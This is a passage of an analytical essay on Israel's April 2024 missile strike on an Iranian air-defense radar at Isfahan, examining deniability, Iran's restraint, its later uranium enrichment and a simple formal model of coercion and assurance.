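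Iran could take little comfort from Israel's choice of the engagement radar. CSIS treats that radar as a reassuring target because it is the "shortest-range radar" in the air-defense complex and does not locate threats, a description that fits the S-300's own set of radars. But an attacker about to send in bombers needs to stop the defenders from shooting, and the engagement radar is the most useful one to destroy for that purpose.

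Any reassurance that the sky was clear had to come from the early-warning radars that were still working. But officials told The New York Times that the Israeli weapon had reached its target undetected, so Iranian commanders had just learned that a weapon could be in the air without appearing on their screens.

A weaker form of the argument still holds, because a large raid is much harder to hide than a missile or two. According to Bronk, defeating a modern air-defense network takes long-range missiles, jamming, stealth aircraft, and a way to find and track the batteries. Iran's network was less formidable than the Russian and Chinese ones he had in mind, but a serious attack on the nuclear sites would still have involved many aircraft and probably strikes on several radars at about the same time. Iran's remaining radars and its commanders around the country would very likely have detected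 some of that.

Iran instead saw one damaged radar, some small drones and a report of a suspicious object over Tabriz. As the night went on and nothing else happened, a larger attack became less likely. The small size of the strike and the quiet afterwards therefore probably did more to calm Iran than the type of radar did.

This kind of reassurance takes time to work, and the danger is greatest before it does. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has to decide early, when it knows least, whether to fire them. That night, Iran's nuclear sites were intact, and it had no nuclear weapons that an Israeli first strike might destroy. If it had stood to lose more in the first half hour, it might have found it harder to wait.

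Striking an air-defense radar, even if sincerely meant as a warning, also makes a later attack easier. Until Iran repaired or replaced the radar, its defenses around Isfahan were weaker, and Israel could have changed its mind and attacked the following week. Iran had no way to verify that it wouldn't. Israel could have reduced this problem by hitting a target whose loss wouldn't help a later raid, such as an empty hangar, but the threat to the nuclear sites would then have been much less clear.

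An attack on Iran's early-warning radars would have increased the ambiguity, because Iran would have been less able to tell whether bombers were coming. Ukraine's attacks on Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 raised the same worry about a nuclear-armed country.

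## How Israeli silence and Iranian denial helped both sides stop

In the week after the strike, Israel did not claim it, and Iran did not admit that it had suffered any real harm. Iran's leaders therefore had less to avenge in public, and Israel did nothing to pressure them into responding. Within two days, newspapers had reported most of what happened, but neither government changed its public position.

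### The statements of the first week

Israeli officials were under a gag order on 19 April, but two politicians from the governing coalition ignored it. Tally Gotliv, a lawmaker from Netanyahu's party, wrote of a morning of pride and hoped that Israel would "regain the power of deterrence". Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister, had called for an overwhelming response and posted a single Hebrew word that The Iran Primer translates as "weak". Yair Lapid, the opposition leader, replied that Ben-Gvir had managed to "mock and shame Israel from Tehran to Washington". These posts made it clear that Israel had attacked Iran, but neither the prime minister nor the army said anything that Iran would have had to answer.

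American officials were just as quiet on the record, as Flaherty and Raddatz (2024) describe in *Nothing to see here*. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told reporters that he would be "incredibly boring" and say only that the United States had taken no part in offensive operations. The White House's national security spokesman, who had briefed at length all week, did not appear. One official, speaking anonymously, explained the silence by saying, "In the end, we're trying to stop a war here."

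Anonymous officials said much more about the strike. The senior US official who called it a signal of Israel's capabilities also said that Israel "was not looking to escalate the situation", according to the version carried by the local station 6abc. Israel National News reported that an Israeli official had described the signal to The Washington Post in similar terms.

A spokesman for Iran's civilian space agency denied any air attack from abroad and mocked a "failed and humiliating attempt to fly quadcopters". Iranian media and some officials blamed "infiltrators" instead of Israel, which removed the need to retaliate, according to Reuters' *Tehran plays down reported Israeli attacks, signals no retaliation*. The foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, told NBC News that what happened "was not a strike" and that the drones were "more like toys that our children play with".

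He also said in the interview that Iran would not react as long as Israel attempted no "new adventurism", but that if Israel took decisive action "and this is proven to us", the response would be immediate and "to the maximum", according to The Jerusalem Post. The condition about proof was useful to Iran because its own government would decide when Israel's involvement had been proven.

By Monday 22 April, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman was calling the event a "harassment attack" that had done no damage and was "not worthy of addressing", according to the AP report carried by ABC News. He thus acknowledged some kind of attack and denied only that it did harm.

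Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, did not mention the Israeli strike in his best-known remarks of that week, which he made to the heads of the armed forces on 21 April. He spoke instead about Iran's own barrage, saying that the number of missiles fired and the number that hit were "of secondary importance". Gambrell (2024), in *Iran's supreme leader tacitly acknowledges Tehran hit little in its massive attack*, and Bloomberg's *Iran’s Supreme Leader* (2024) both note the omission. It was probably deliberate, because a missile had hit one of the armed forces' best air-defense systems only two days earlier.

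### How deniability can limit a conflict

In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson examines why governments hide military action from the public even when their rivals can see it. He begins with the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots for two years. US intelligence knew about the Soviet role, but neither government disclosed it publicly. A July 1952 review estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military personnel were involved.

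In Carson's explanation, both governments wanted to keep the war limited but saw two ways they could lose control of it. Hawks at home would demand revenge if they learned that Soviet and American forces were killing each other, and each government might doubt that its rival wanted limits at all. Secrecy kept the hawks uninformed. It also gave each government evidence of the other's intentions, because a rival that was working to hide its role probably did not want a bigger war.

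Carson calls the rival's silence "collusion", by which he mostly means tacit cooperation, as Lawfare's review points out. Israel and Iran did not need an agreement to cooperate, and there is no public evidence of one. Israel did not claim the strike, so Iran's leaders had no boast to answer. They told the public that a few small drones had done no damage, so by that account there was nothing to avenge. Israel did not contradict them. If Netanyahu had released footage of a missile hitting the radar, Iranian officials would have had to choose between looking dishonest and looking weak. Each government could also see the other passing up chances to escalate, which made it easier to believe that the other had finished.

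Carson mentions the covert side of the Iran-Israel rivalry as an example of collusion. But his theory is about outside powers that send personnel into someone else's war, and his main cases lasted for years. Isfahan was a single strike on a rival's own territory, where people heard the explosions and airports closed. The theory explains why denial could help there, but its success in the historical cases is only indirect evidence that denial did help.

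Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) collects reviews in which other scholars question parts of Carson's theory, along with his reply. John Schuessler thinks the theory works because the stakes in Carson's cases were moderate, with major powers fighting secretly in conflicts they could accept losing. He does not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. When a government thinks losing would be worse than escalation, it has little reason to help its enemy save face. The stakes on 19 April were low enough to fit his argument, because Iran had lost one radar and still had its nuclear sites.

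Jessica Weeks objects that leaders who act covertly may look passive to their own voters. Ben-Gvir's post is a very good example of this. Carson replies that press coverage of an open secret can reassure hawks that their leader has acted, although it also makes escalation somewhat harder to control. Israeli leaks could have reassured hawks in this way. Semafor reported that two Israeli defense officials confirmed the strike to The New York Times within hours, so Israelis knew their government had hit back even though it had not said so.

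### A message for commanders and a story for the public

Israel needed Iran's commanders to understand that a missile had got through their defenses, or the strike could not deter them. But Iran would find it hard not to retaliate if everybody acknowledged the strike, so Israel also needed Iranian officials to be able to tell the public that no missile had got through.

The burned radar did the most to help both sides stop, because Iranian commanders could inspect it and the public could not. The drones also helped, because they gave Iranian officials something real to talk about. Israeli officials said only that the drones were meant to confuse the air defenses, so Israel may not have intended this effect. But they did tell Bergman and Kingsley that Israel wanted to let Iran move on without responding in kind.

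Iran's commanders may have believed Israel's message even though Israel would not publicly stand behind it. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue in *Covert Communication* that rivals can both understand and believe covert signals. They found that adversaries noticed Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan and drew conclusions about the sponsor's resolve. The operations were convincing because the sponsor spent resources it could not recover, risked retaliation, and took political risks at home.

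The Isfahan strike meets some of these standards better than others. A few missiles cost Israel little, but the risk of retaliation was serious because Iran had attacked Israel directly only five days before. Netanyahu also took some political risk with coalition partners who wanted a bigger attack and with President Biden, who had advised against any attack.

O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, points out that covert action usually carries fewer of these costs and risks than open action, so a rival could just as well read it as a sign of weakness. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader cannot realistically act openly, the rival compares the covert operation with doing nothing. Their answer fits the Isfahan case, because Israel was under heavy pressure to do nothing. But if Iran believed that this pressure ruled out a larger attack, it also had reason to doubt the implied threat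 to its nuclear sites.

O'Rourke also asks whether covert action can show that a state is willing to do anything beyond more covert action. If it can't, the strike was weak evidence that Israel would openly bomb Natanz.

News reports challenged Iran's public account almost immediately. Fassihi and Bergman (2024), in *Strike Was Meant to Show Iran that Israel Could Paralyze Its Defenses*, reported on 20 April that an Israeli weapon had damaged an air-defense system, citing both Iranian and Western officials. Satellite images followed, and by 22 April news outlets around the world had reported on them.

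Unnamed officials delivered the threat and the reassurance while their superiors declined to comment, but this may not have been planned. Israeli sources told The Jerusalem Post that it was not clear why the Pentagon had leaked the attack, so at least some of the Israelis involved had not expected the leak.

Israel and Iran showed restraint even after the strike leaked. In Goddard's roundtable, Dan Reiter asks why the "fig leaf of public denial" matters when everyone knows what is going on. Carson answers by distinguishing exposure from acknowledgment. The world knows about Israel's nuclear weapons, for instance, but Israel does not officially acknowledge them. By not acknowledging an attack, a government still signals to its rival that it wants to keep the conflict limited, even after the press has exposed the attack. This also leaves the rival's government free to dismiss the reports. Iran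 could reject an unnamed official's account and claim that a burn mark was a shadow, but it would have had more trouble dismissing an announcement by Israel's prime minister.

Iran's denial could also work without convincing everyone, because it mainly had to keep the people who could punish the leadership for inaction from making an issue of the strike. Many of them were Revolutionary Guard veterans with good military contacts, who probably knew or guessed the truth. A story about toys would hardly have stopped them if they had badly wanted revenge.

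### Why Iran did not retaliate

The attack in Damascus shows that an attacker's silence is not enough to prevent retaliation if the victim cannot plausibly deny the attack. Three weeks later, news agencies were still calling it a "suspected" or "presumed" Israeli strike, but Iran had already responded with the largest attack it had ever made on Israel. Israel had killed senior officers in a foreign capital, and Iran could not dismiss that as the work of quadcopters, as it did with the strike at Isfahan.

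The small scale of the damage at Isfahan mattered mainly because the strike apparently killed nobody and few people could see what it had hit. Iran had still lost more militarily than Israel, so its leaders would have had a reason to fire again if they had been trying to match the damage.

Fear of a larger war explains what Iran's leaders wanted better than the choice of target or the denial does, and the best evidence for this seems to predate the strike. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 19 April that Russian and Iranian leaders had spoken by phone the previous day, and that Russia had told Israel that Iran was "not seeking escalation". If Russia told Israel this before the strike, Iran wanted to avoid escalation before it knew what Israel would hit, so neither the choice of a radar nor the denial can have created that wish. However, Lavrov was speaking for a government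 friendly to Iran, and an Iranian general publicly threatened Israel's nuclear sites on the same day as those calls.

Iran also had practical reasons for caution. After its first barrage failed, a second would probably have achieved little, and it might have led Israel to revive its larger plans. This is an inference from Iran's situation, since no Iranian record of the decision is public.

Iran's satisfaction with its barrage may have made it easier to stop. Khamenei told his commanders that they had managed to "minimise costs and maximise gains", according to Dawn (2024). The Iran Primer records that President Ebrahim Raisi had already claimed on 17 April that the operation had collapsed Israel's "false hegemony". Both men would probably have said such things whatever they believed, so their words are weak evidence of satisfaction. But Iran had declared a victory and announced that the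 operation was over, so it could stop without appearing beaten.

Salami's public threat of 14 April to respond from Iranian soil to any further Israeli attack was still a problem. Iran now had to carry out the threat, visibly abandon it, or claim that no serious attack had taken place. Denial was probably most valuable here, because Iran could tell its public that only toys had flown over Isfahan and that Israel had therefore not tested the threat.

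Most plausibly, Iran's leaders already wanted to stop, because they feared a larger war and could present their barrage as a success. Because Israel's strike killed no one, they could deny it, which made restraint less embarrassing. They might have held back even if Israel had claimed the strike, but doing so would have hurt them more politically.

Denial also risked encouraging another strike. Carson told E-International Relations that collusion creates a moral hazard, because a state that expects its rival to keep quiet has less to fear from intervening and may do so more readily. By pretending that nothing much had happened, Iran gave Israel some reason to think it could hit Iranian soil again without a reply. But Israel could not be sure. Danny Citrinowicz, who served for 25 years in Israeli military intelligence, told The Iran Primer that Iran's new red lines were still unknown, and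 asked what would happen the next time Israel struck Iranian interests in Syria.

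## What Iran did after the strike

Iran did not retaliate in April 2024, but it attacked Israel directly again on 1 October. It also kept enriching uranium, at about the same rate as before until December and much faster after that. Whether the strike succeeded depends on what Israel wanted from it, which Israel never said publicly. The target and the comments of anonymous officials fit four aims: ending the April exchange, deterring another direct attack, slowing the nuclear program, and restoring belief that Israel could reach targets deep inside Iran.

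### Ending the April exchange

The strike achieved this aim if Iran did not retaliate and the exchange would otherwise have continued. Iran did not retaliate, and it launched nothing at Israel from its own soil for more than five months.

The exchange may already have been over when Israel struck. On 13 April, the day Iran's barrage began, its mission to the United Nations called the matter "now concluded", as Davenport (2024) records in *Iran-Israel Tensions May Push Iran to Rethink Nuclear Arms*. If Israel had taken Biden's advice and done nothing, the exchange would probably have ended five days earlier, so the strike only added risk.

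Doing nothing may not have been politically possible for Netanyahu's government, though, and the cabinet had discussed much larger attacks. Compared with those, the strike was a low-risk way for Israel to end the exchange. Ali Vaez, who directs International Crisis Group's work on Iran, thought the strike also showed Tehran that Iran's much larger operation had failed to deter Israel, according to The Iran Primer.

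The strike achieved this aim, although Iran had its own reasons to stop, above all fear of a larger war. Israel struck last without restarting the fighting, which is a smaller achievement than making Iran stop.

### Deterring another direct attack

The strike would count as a success if Iran later had a reason to attack Israel from Iranian territory and held back because it feared the response. For about three months, Iran had no unusual reason to attack. Then, on 31 July, a bomb in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of the Palestinian group Hamas, who was there for the inauguration of Iran's new president. On 27 September, an Israeli airstrike in Beirut killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, and Abbas Nilforoushan, a Revolutionary Guard general.

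Four days later, Iran fired at least 180 ballistic missiles at Israel in two waves, citing the three deaths as its reason. According to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel*, the main targets appeared to be two air bases and the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Several missiles hit the bases but did not damage any aircraft. The only person reported killed was a Palestinian in the West Bank.

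Iran changed its methods between the April and October barrages. It reportedly gave 72 hours' notice of the first, which opened with slow drones that took hours to arrive. Krzyzaniak (2024), in *Iran's Second Missile Attack on Israel*, notes that the second came with little or no warning, used only ballistic missiles, and lasted less than 45 minutes. Eisenstadt and Nadimi (2024), in *Can Iran Restore Its Missile Mojo?*, estimate that about half of the ballistic missiles malfunctioned after launch in April, compared with about 20 of 200 in October. Iran's commanders seem to have concluded from April that they needed a better barrage, although Israel had wanted to deter another attack.

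By 1 October at the latest, the strike had failed to deter Iran. It might have worked until then, but there are several other explanations for the quiet months. Iran's first barrage had failed, but its leaders had called it a victory anyway. President Raisi died in a helicopter crash in May, and Iran spent the early summer choosing his successor. Salami had threatened to answer strikes on Iranian interests from Iran's own soil, and Iran did not do so when Israel kept striking those interests in Syria. But Iran had also tolerated such strikes for years before April.

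A rough calculation illustrates how little the quiet can prove. Suppose that an undeterred Iran would have attacked Israel directly about once a year on average, at random times. (This rate is a guess.) The chance of no attack in the 165 days between the strike and 1 October would then be

e^(−165/365) ≈ 0.64

Suppose an observer thought on 19 April that the strike was equally likely to have deterred Iran completely or to have had no effect. After 165 quiet days, which had a probability of 0.64 if the strike had no effect, that observer should raise the probability of deterrence from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 0.64), or about 61 percent. Assuming a lower attack rate would make the increase even smaller, and that assumption is easy to defend because Iran had attacked Israel from its own territory only once in the 45 years since its revolution.

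The two months after Haniyeh's death are a better test, because Iran had a strong reason to attack and was publicly threatening to do so. Iran International's *Khamenei's missile gambit exposes Iran to a crushing Israeli response* (2024) calls them months of hesitation. Fear of Israeli retaliation may well have contributed to the delay, and the Isfahan strike may have added to that fear. But no public evidence separates the strike's effect from that of Israel's air force in general or the American forces in the region.

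The killing of Haniyeh also weakened any assurance Iran had taken from the quiet after Isfahan. Iran had not retaliated for the strike, and three months later Israel killed a guest of the Iranian government in Tehran. Grajewski (2024), in *Iran Has Shown Its Vulnerabilities*, writes that one lesson of the killing was that inaction could harm Iran. If Iran's leaders expected further attacks whether or not they retaliated, the threat behind the Isfahan strike gave them much less reason to hold back.

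### Slowing the nuclear program

The most important uranium here is enriched to 60 percent, meaning 60 percent of it is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, a short technical step from 60. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that about 42 kg of the 60 percent uranium is enough for one bomb if Iran enriches it further, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS.

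If the strike slowed the program, production of this material should have fallen soon after 19 April. The stock alone is a poor guide to production, because it can grow even while production slows and can shrink when Iran dilutes some of it. The table therefore also gives a monthly production rate. The stocks come from the IAEA's quarterly reports, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Each rate is the change in stock plus the amount Iran diluted, divided by the length of the period in 30-day months.

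| Date | Stock at 60% (kg) | Change since previous report (kg) | Average monthly gain before dilution (kg) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2024 | 121.5 | −6.8 | 7 | IAEA, February 2024 |
| 11 May 2024 | 142.1 | +20.6 | 7 | IAEA, May 2024 |
| 17 August 2024 | 164.7 | +22.6 | 9 | IAEA, August 2024 |
| 26 October 2024 | 182.3 | +17.6 | 8 | IAEA, November 2024 |
| 8 February 2025 | 274.8 | +92.5 | 26 | IAEA, May 2025 |
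| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 | +133.8 | 38 | IAEA, May 2025 |

The stock counts only uranium in gas form, and Iran had another 2 kg in other forms throughout. The last rate excludes 8.3 kg that Iran added by mixing less-enriched uranium into the stock.

Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew in 15 months from enough for just under three bombs to enough for nearly ten. The strike came 22 days before the May 2024 measurement, so the first full measurement period after it ran from May to August. Iran produced slightly more per month in that period than before. It diluted 5.9 kg soon after 11 May, but this is weak evidence of a concession because it had diluted 31.8 kg the previous winter, before the strike.

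Iran also expanded its uranium enrichment program. In a letter of 13 June 2024, it told the IAEA that it would install and start up more cascades, which are groups of centrifuges linked so that each stage enriches the uranium further. By late August it had installed eight new cascades at Fordow, its most deeply buried enrichment site, and had started up 15 others at Natanz.

Iran's production of 60 percent enriched uranium rose steeply in December. On 5 December, Iran began feeding uranium enriched to 20 percent, rather than 5 percent, into two cascades at Fordow that were already making 60 percent material. Most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, so the same centrifuges could now produce far more. Murphy (2025), in *Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock jumps, IAEA reports say*, puts total output at 35 to 40 kg a month, compared with 6 to 9 kg before.

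So the program did not slow down. Israel had not publicly demanded that Iran stop enriching, so this does not show that the strike failed to compel Iran. Israel may have made a demand privately, but there is no public evidence that it did. The figures do count against the idea that a frightening demonstration near the nuclear sites would make Iran more cautious about the program even without a demand.

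The production figures are also not evidence that the strike backfired. Production hardly changed for more than seven months after the strike. By the time it jumped, Israel had killed Nasrallah and bombed Iran on a much larger scale, and Donald Trump had won the US presidential election. Any of these events is a more likely cause of the jump than the damage to one radar.

Iran came closest to slowing down in mid-November 2024, when it discussed with the IAEA whether it might stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Two days later, inspectors confirmed that it had begun preparing to stop. This followed a specific proposal that inspectors could check, but it also came three weeks after Israel's larger attack, so military pressure may have helped. Less than three weeks later, Iran sped up production instead.

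### Nuclear doctrine and protection of the sites

The day before the strike, Haghtalab had warned that Israeli threats might lead Iran to revise its nuclear doctrine, and other officials returned to the subject afterward. On 9 May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran would build a nuclear weapon if its existence were threatened (Reuters, *Iran to Change Nuclear Doctrine if Existence Threatened*, 2024). He added that an Israeli attack on the nuclear facilities would change Iran's deterrence. His conditions were stricter than Haghtalab's, because a threat to the nuclear sites was no longer enough.

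Calls to revise Iran's nuclear doctrine grew louder in the autumn. On 9 October, 39 members of parliament asked the Supreme National Security Council to change it, according to AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. AGSIW links the debate to Hezbollah's losses, which had deprived Iran of its main deterrent against Israel. Grajewski (2024), in *Iran Is at a Strategic Crossroads*, thought the October escalation might push Tehran to make more use of its ability to build a bomb quickly.

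These statements were threats meant to deter an attack, and none announced a decision. After Israel's October strikes, the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, quoted Kharrazi as saying, "We have no decision to produce a nuclear bomb". In a July policy paper, Davenport (2024) argued that the April confrontation showed Iran's nuclear strategy shifting in response to its security situation. That seems right, but she was writing about the whole confrontation, not the Isfahan strike alone.

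There is little sign that the strike led Iran to disperse or harden its nuclear sites. On 18 April, before the strike, Haghtalab said that the organization responsible for protecting Iran's infrastructure had plans to meet any Israeli threat, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, April 18, 2024*. The new centrifuges at Fordow are not good evidence that the strike pushed Iran to move to safer ground, because IAEA inspectors had already seen Iran preparing the hall for them in February. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan only in June 2025, nearly 14 months after the strike and one day before Israel attacked the nuclear program. Iran could have taken precautions in secret, so their absence from public sources is only weak evidence that it took none.

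### Restoring belief in Israel's reach

This aim depended on persuading Iran's leaders. Foreign observers were easily persuaded. A commentary in The Japan Times (2024), published the day after Iran's October barrage, treated the Isfahan strike as proof of what Israel could do.

It is harder to establish what Iran's leaders thought, but their conduct in October suggests they did not trust their air defenses. While Israel prepared its response to Iran's second barrage, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi lobbied at least nine governments in the region not to let Israel use their airspace, according to Grajewski. A government confident of stopping the attack at its own border would have had less reason to do this. But Iran might have lobbied anyway, since any government would want its enemy to have fewer routes, and Iran by then expected a much larger attack than April's.

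That attack came on 26 October. Israel said that it used more than 100 aircraft, and the first wave aimed to destroy air defenses. As at Isfahan, the aircraft apparently fired ballistic missiles from outside Iran, this time from Syrian and Iraqi airspace. Grajewski cites reports that they targeted four S-300 batteries, which would be all of Iran's if Russia delivered only four. Six months after Isfahan, Iran had still not found a way to protect these systems. Its leaders may have understood the weakness but been unable to fix it.

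Iran may not have lost much belief in Israel's threats before the strike. Davenport notes that Israel had been sabotaging nuclear facilities and assassinating scientists inside Iran for years. The strike was further evidence that an Israeli aircraft could hit a defended target from far away, but it didn't show that Israel could destroy Fordow, which Davenport expected would require American bombs larger than any Israel could use.

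The strike was most successful at showing that Israel could get past Iran's air defenses. But this had limited value, because Iran still fired 180 missiles at Israel in October. Iran's leaders could believe that Israel was able to hit back hard and still decide that doing nothing after Nasrallah's death would be worse for them.

### The later wars

In October 2024 Israel hit air defenses and missile factories and again left the main nuclear sites alone, partly under American pressure. On 13 June 2025 it began attacking them too. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which badly damaged the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the June attacks began, and inspectors then lost track of it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei,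 beginning a war in which Iran struck data centers in the Gulf. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April. A memorandum followed in June, but the two sides have traded strikes since, according to the Council on Foreign Relations page *Conflict With Iran*.

Analysts writing in 2024 mostly saw the April crisis as a step toward more fighting, even when they admired the strike. CSIS credited Israel with avoiding a war that month but judged that the crisis had made the Middle East more dangerous, because both countries had crossed important thresholds and might be more willing to do so again. Vaez told The National (2024) in late April that the next round could be "even more dangerous" because the two sides had begun to rewrite the rules. After Israel's October attack, Grajewski described a cycle in which each side kept testing the other's red lines.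 She put much of the blame on Iran's barrages, which were meant to deter Israel but instead exposed how weak Iran's defenses were.

None of them knew about the wars of 2025 and 2026, and the radar strike alone doesn't explain those wars. Iran's barrage of 13 April broke a much older taboo than Israel's reply did, and Iran's growing uranium stock gave Israel a reason to attack that was unrelated to the radar strike. But the strike did give Israel a low-risk test of whether it could fire missiles at an Iranian base without a reply, and Iran did not reply that April.

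## When a demonstration changes a rival's decision

By October 2024 Iran had good evidence that Israel could get past its air defenses, and it attacked Israel anyway. Besides the attacker's capability, a threatened government has to judge whether the attacker would carry out the threat, how much giving in would lose it, and whether giving in would keep it safe. A short formula shows how these judgments combine, and why a demonstration strike can prove the attacker's capability without changing the rival's decision.

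### A model of the rival's choice

In *The Art of Coercion*, political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) models coercion as a decision tree. One state issues a threat, and its rival defies the threat or concedes. In both cases, the first state then chooses whether to punish. Simpler models leave out that choice after a concession, on the assumption that no state would take on the burden of punishing a rival that has already conceded.

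Attaching odds to the branches gives a rough condition for compliance. The rival complies when

p·r·C > K + q·C

The left side is what the rival expects to lose by defying the threat. Here p is the rival's estimate of the chance that the attacker can carry out the threat, r is its estimate of the chance that the attacker will do so if it can, and C is the loss from an attack. The right side is what the rival expects to lose by complying. K is the loss from giving up whatever the attacker wants stopped, and q is the chance that the attacker strikes even if the rival complies.

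The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not measure any real government's beliefs. They set C at 100 and K at 20.

| Situation | p | r | q | Cost of defying | Cost of complying | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 15 | 20 | Defies |
| After the demonstration | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0 | 38 | 20 | Complies |
| After it, but the rival doubts the assurance | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 38 | 40 | Defies |
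| After the rival hardens the target, with perfect assurance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 16 | 20 | Defies |

The demonstration works at first because it raises the rival's loss for defying from 15 to 38, mostly through the increase in p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 would have brought the loss to 28.5 on its own, while raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 would have brought it only to 20, the same as the loss for complying.

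Dividing both sides by C and moving q to the left gives

p·r − q > K/C

So the rival complies only if defying increases its chance of attack by more than K/C, which is 20 percentage points in this example. If q is at least as large as p·r, the rival expects an attack to be at least as likely if it complies as if it defies, so threatening greater destruction (a larger C) cannot make it comply.

Since p cannot exceed 1, a demonstration of capability can change the rival's decision only if r is larger than K/C + q. If the rival puts r at 0.2, even complete proof that the attacker could destroy the target only makes defying as costly as complying.

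A demonstration also achieves little if the rival already believed the attacker had the capability. With r at 0.3, raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 adds 13.5 to the rival's expected loss from defying, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds only 1.5. Isfahan may have been closer to the second case, because Israel had been sabotaging nuclear facilities inside Iran for years.

The attacker usually has to guess K. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares coercers to poker players who see only their own cards. It gives the example of Stalin's negotiators in 1939, who spent months trying to find out what Finland would concede and at one point asked over a map whether it would give up a particular island. If they had known the most Finland would concede, they could have demanded exactly that much.

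K can also change after the demonstration. A rival that would lose 38 by defying will comply when K is 20 and defy when K is 40. Something like this probably happened in the autumn of 2024, when Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and doing nothing became much more damaging for Iran. For a government that expects advanced AI to decide its future security, K would be very high from the start. If it thought that falling behind would be as bad as the attack, K would equal C and no threat could satisfy the condition.

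The formula is crude because it treats a government as one person with settled beliefs and takes r as given, although r depends on the retaliation the attacker expects. It still helps show which belief a strike would have to change.

### Why a small strike proves capability better than resolve

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argues that states often communicate their power to hurt by using some of it, and that the damage already done matters much less than the expectation of more. A small strike on a well-defended target is good evidence of capability, because a state without the means could not have carried it out. It is weaker evidence of resolve, because a government that would never order a larger attack can still fire a few missiles.

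*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can give better evidence of their resolve. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that their own citizens would punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilizing troops. Both are better evidence because a leader who is bluffing has a reason not to do them.

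The Isfahan strike did little to make a threat of further strikes credible, because it was inexpensive and Israel did not publicly threaten to do more. Israel's silence made the crisis easier to end, but it also made the threat somewhat less credible.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, qualifies the distinction by noting that mobilizing an army costs money whether or not war follows, but also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive to the state that mobilized. The radar strike may have had a small effect of this second kind by making a later raid easier. But Slantchev also finds that bluffing becomes possible again when the same move has both effects, so a rival should not take even an expensive military move as proof that a state will fight.

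*Flying to Fail* (Post, 2019) argues that air power is an especially weak signal. Compared with other military moves, sending aircraft costs less money, risks fewer lives and less political damage, is less likely to lead to a clash, and hardly changes the balance of power. Post concludes that sending aircraft shows a lack of resolve. The argument applies only partly to Isfahan, because it concerns mobilizing aircraft during a crisis, and a strike on another country's soil carries a greater risk of retaliation.

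Lupton (2020) argues in *The Reputational Costs and Ethical Implications of Coercive Limited Air Strikes* that leaders like limited air strikes because they require less commitment than sending troops, and that targets discount the threat for the same reason. The target then refuses to give in, and the leader has to strike or lose credibility. Limited strikes can therefore draw a government into fighting it wanted to avoid.

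Whether a small strike raises or lowers r depends on what the rival thinks a reluctant attacker would have done. Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that the attacker is determined, meaning that it would carry out the larger threat, and a 70 percent chance that it is reluctant and would not. Suppose also that a determined attacker would choose a small strike 40 percent of the time and something bigger otherwise. If a reluctant attacker would usually do nothing and would choose a small strike only 25 percent of the time, then after seeing one the rival should estimate r at

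(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.41

If a reluctant leader chooses a small strike 25 percent of the time, r is close to the value in the table. But a reluctant leader whose voters insist on some response might choose one 80 percent of the time, as the least that would satisfy them, and r would then be about 0.18. With p at 0.95, the rival no longer doubts the attacker's capability, but it still defies because its expected loss from doing so is only 17.

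Israel's position in April 2024 had elements of both cases. It struck against Biden's advice, which showed some determination. But few Israeli governments could have done nothing after Iran's barrage, and damaging a single radar was close to the minimum response.

*Coercive Signaling, Cognitive Warfare, or Total War?* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay on the war that began that February, argues that a limited attack on infrastructure, such as a desalination plant, shows access, capability and willingness at once. It adds that leaving most of the plant working preserves the attacker's leverage, because the victim still has something to lose. The point about leverage is right, since C stays high only while the valuable target is intact. The claim about willingness is weaker, because damaging part of a plant shows that the attacker will do limited harm, but the rival needs to know whether it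 will do much more.

### The assurance dilemma

A believable threat can fail if the rival doesn't expect giving in to keep it safe. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling points out that "One more step and I shoot" works only if it implies "And if you stop I won't".

He thought assurance was harder in compellence than in deterrence. A state that deters can confirm its promise every day by not shooting while the rival stays where it is. But a state that orders its rival to move back a mile must also convince the rival that it won't demand a second mile, which it can hardly demonstrate in advance unless it has a long record of keeping such promises.

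Pauly argues that the steps that make a threat more believable also tend to weaken the assurance that the rival will be spared if it complies. He calls this the assurance dilemma. An attacker could reassure its rival by locking its weapons away, but then it would have no threat. If it moves the weapons closer, the rival has more reason to fear an attack even if it complies.

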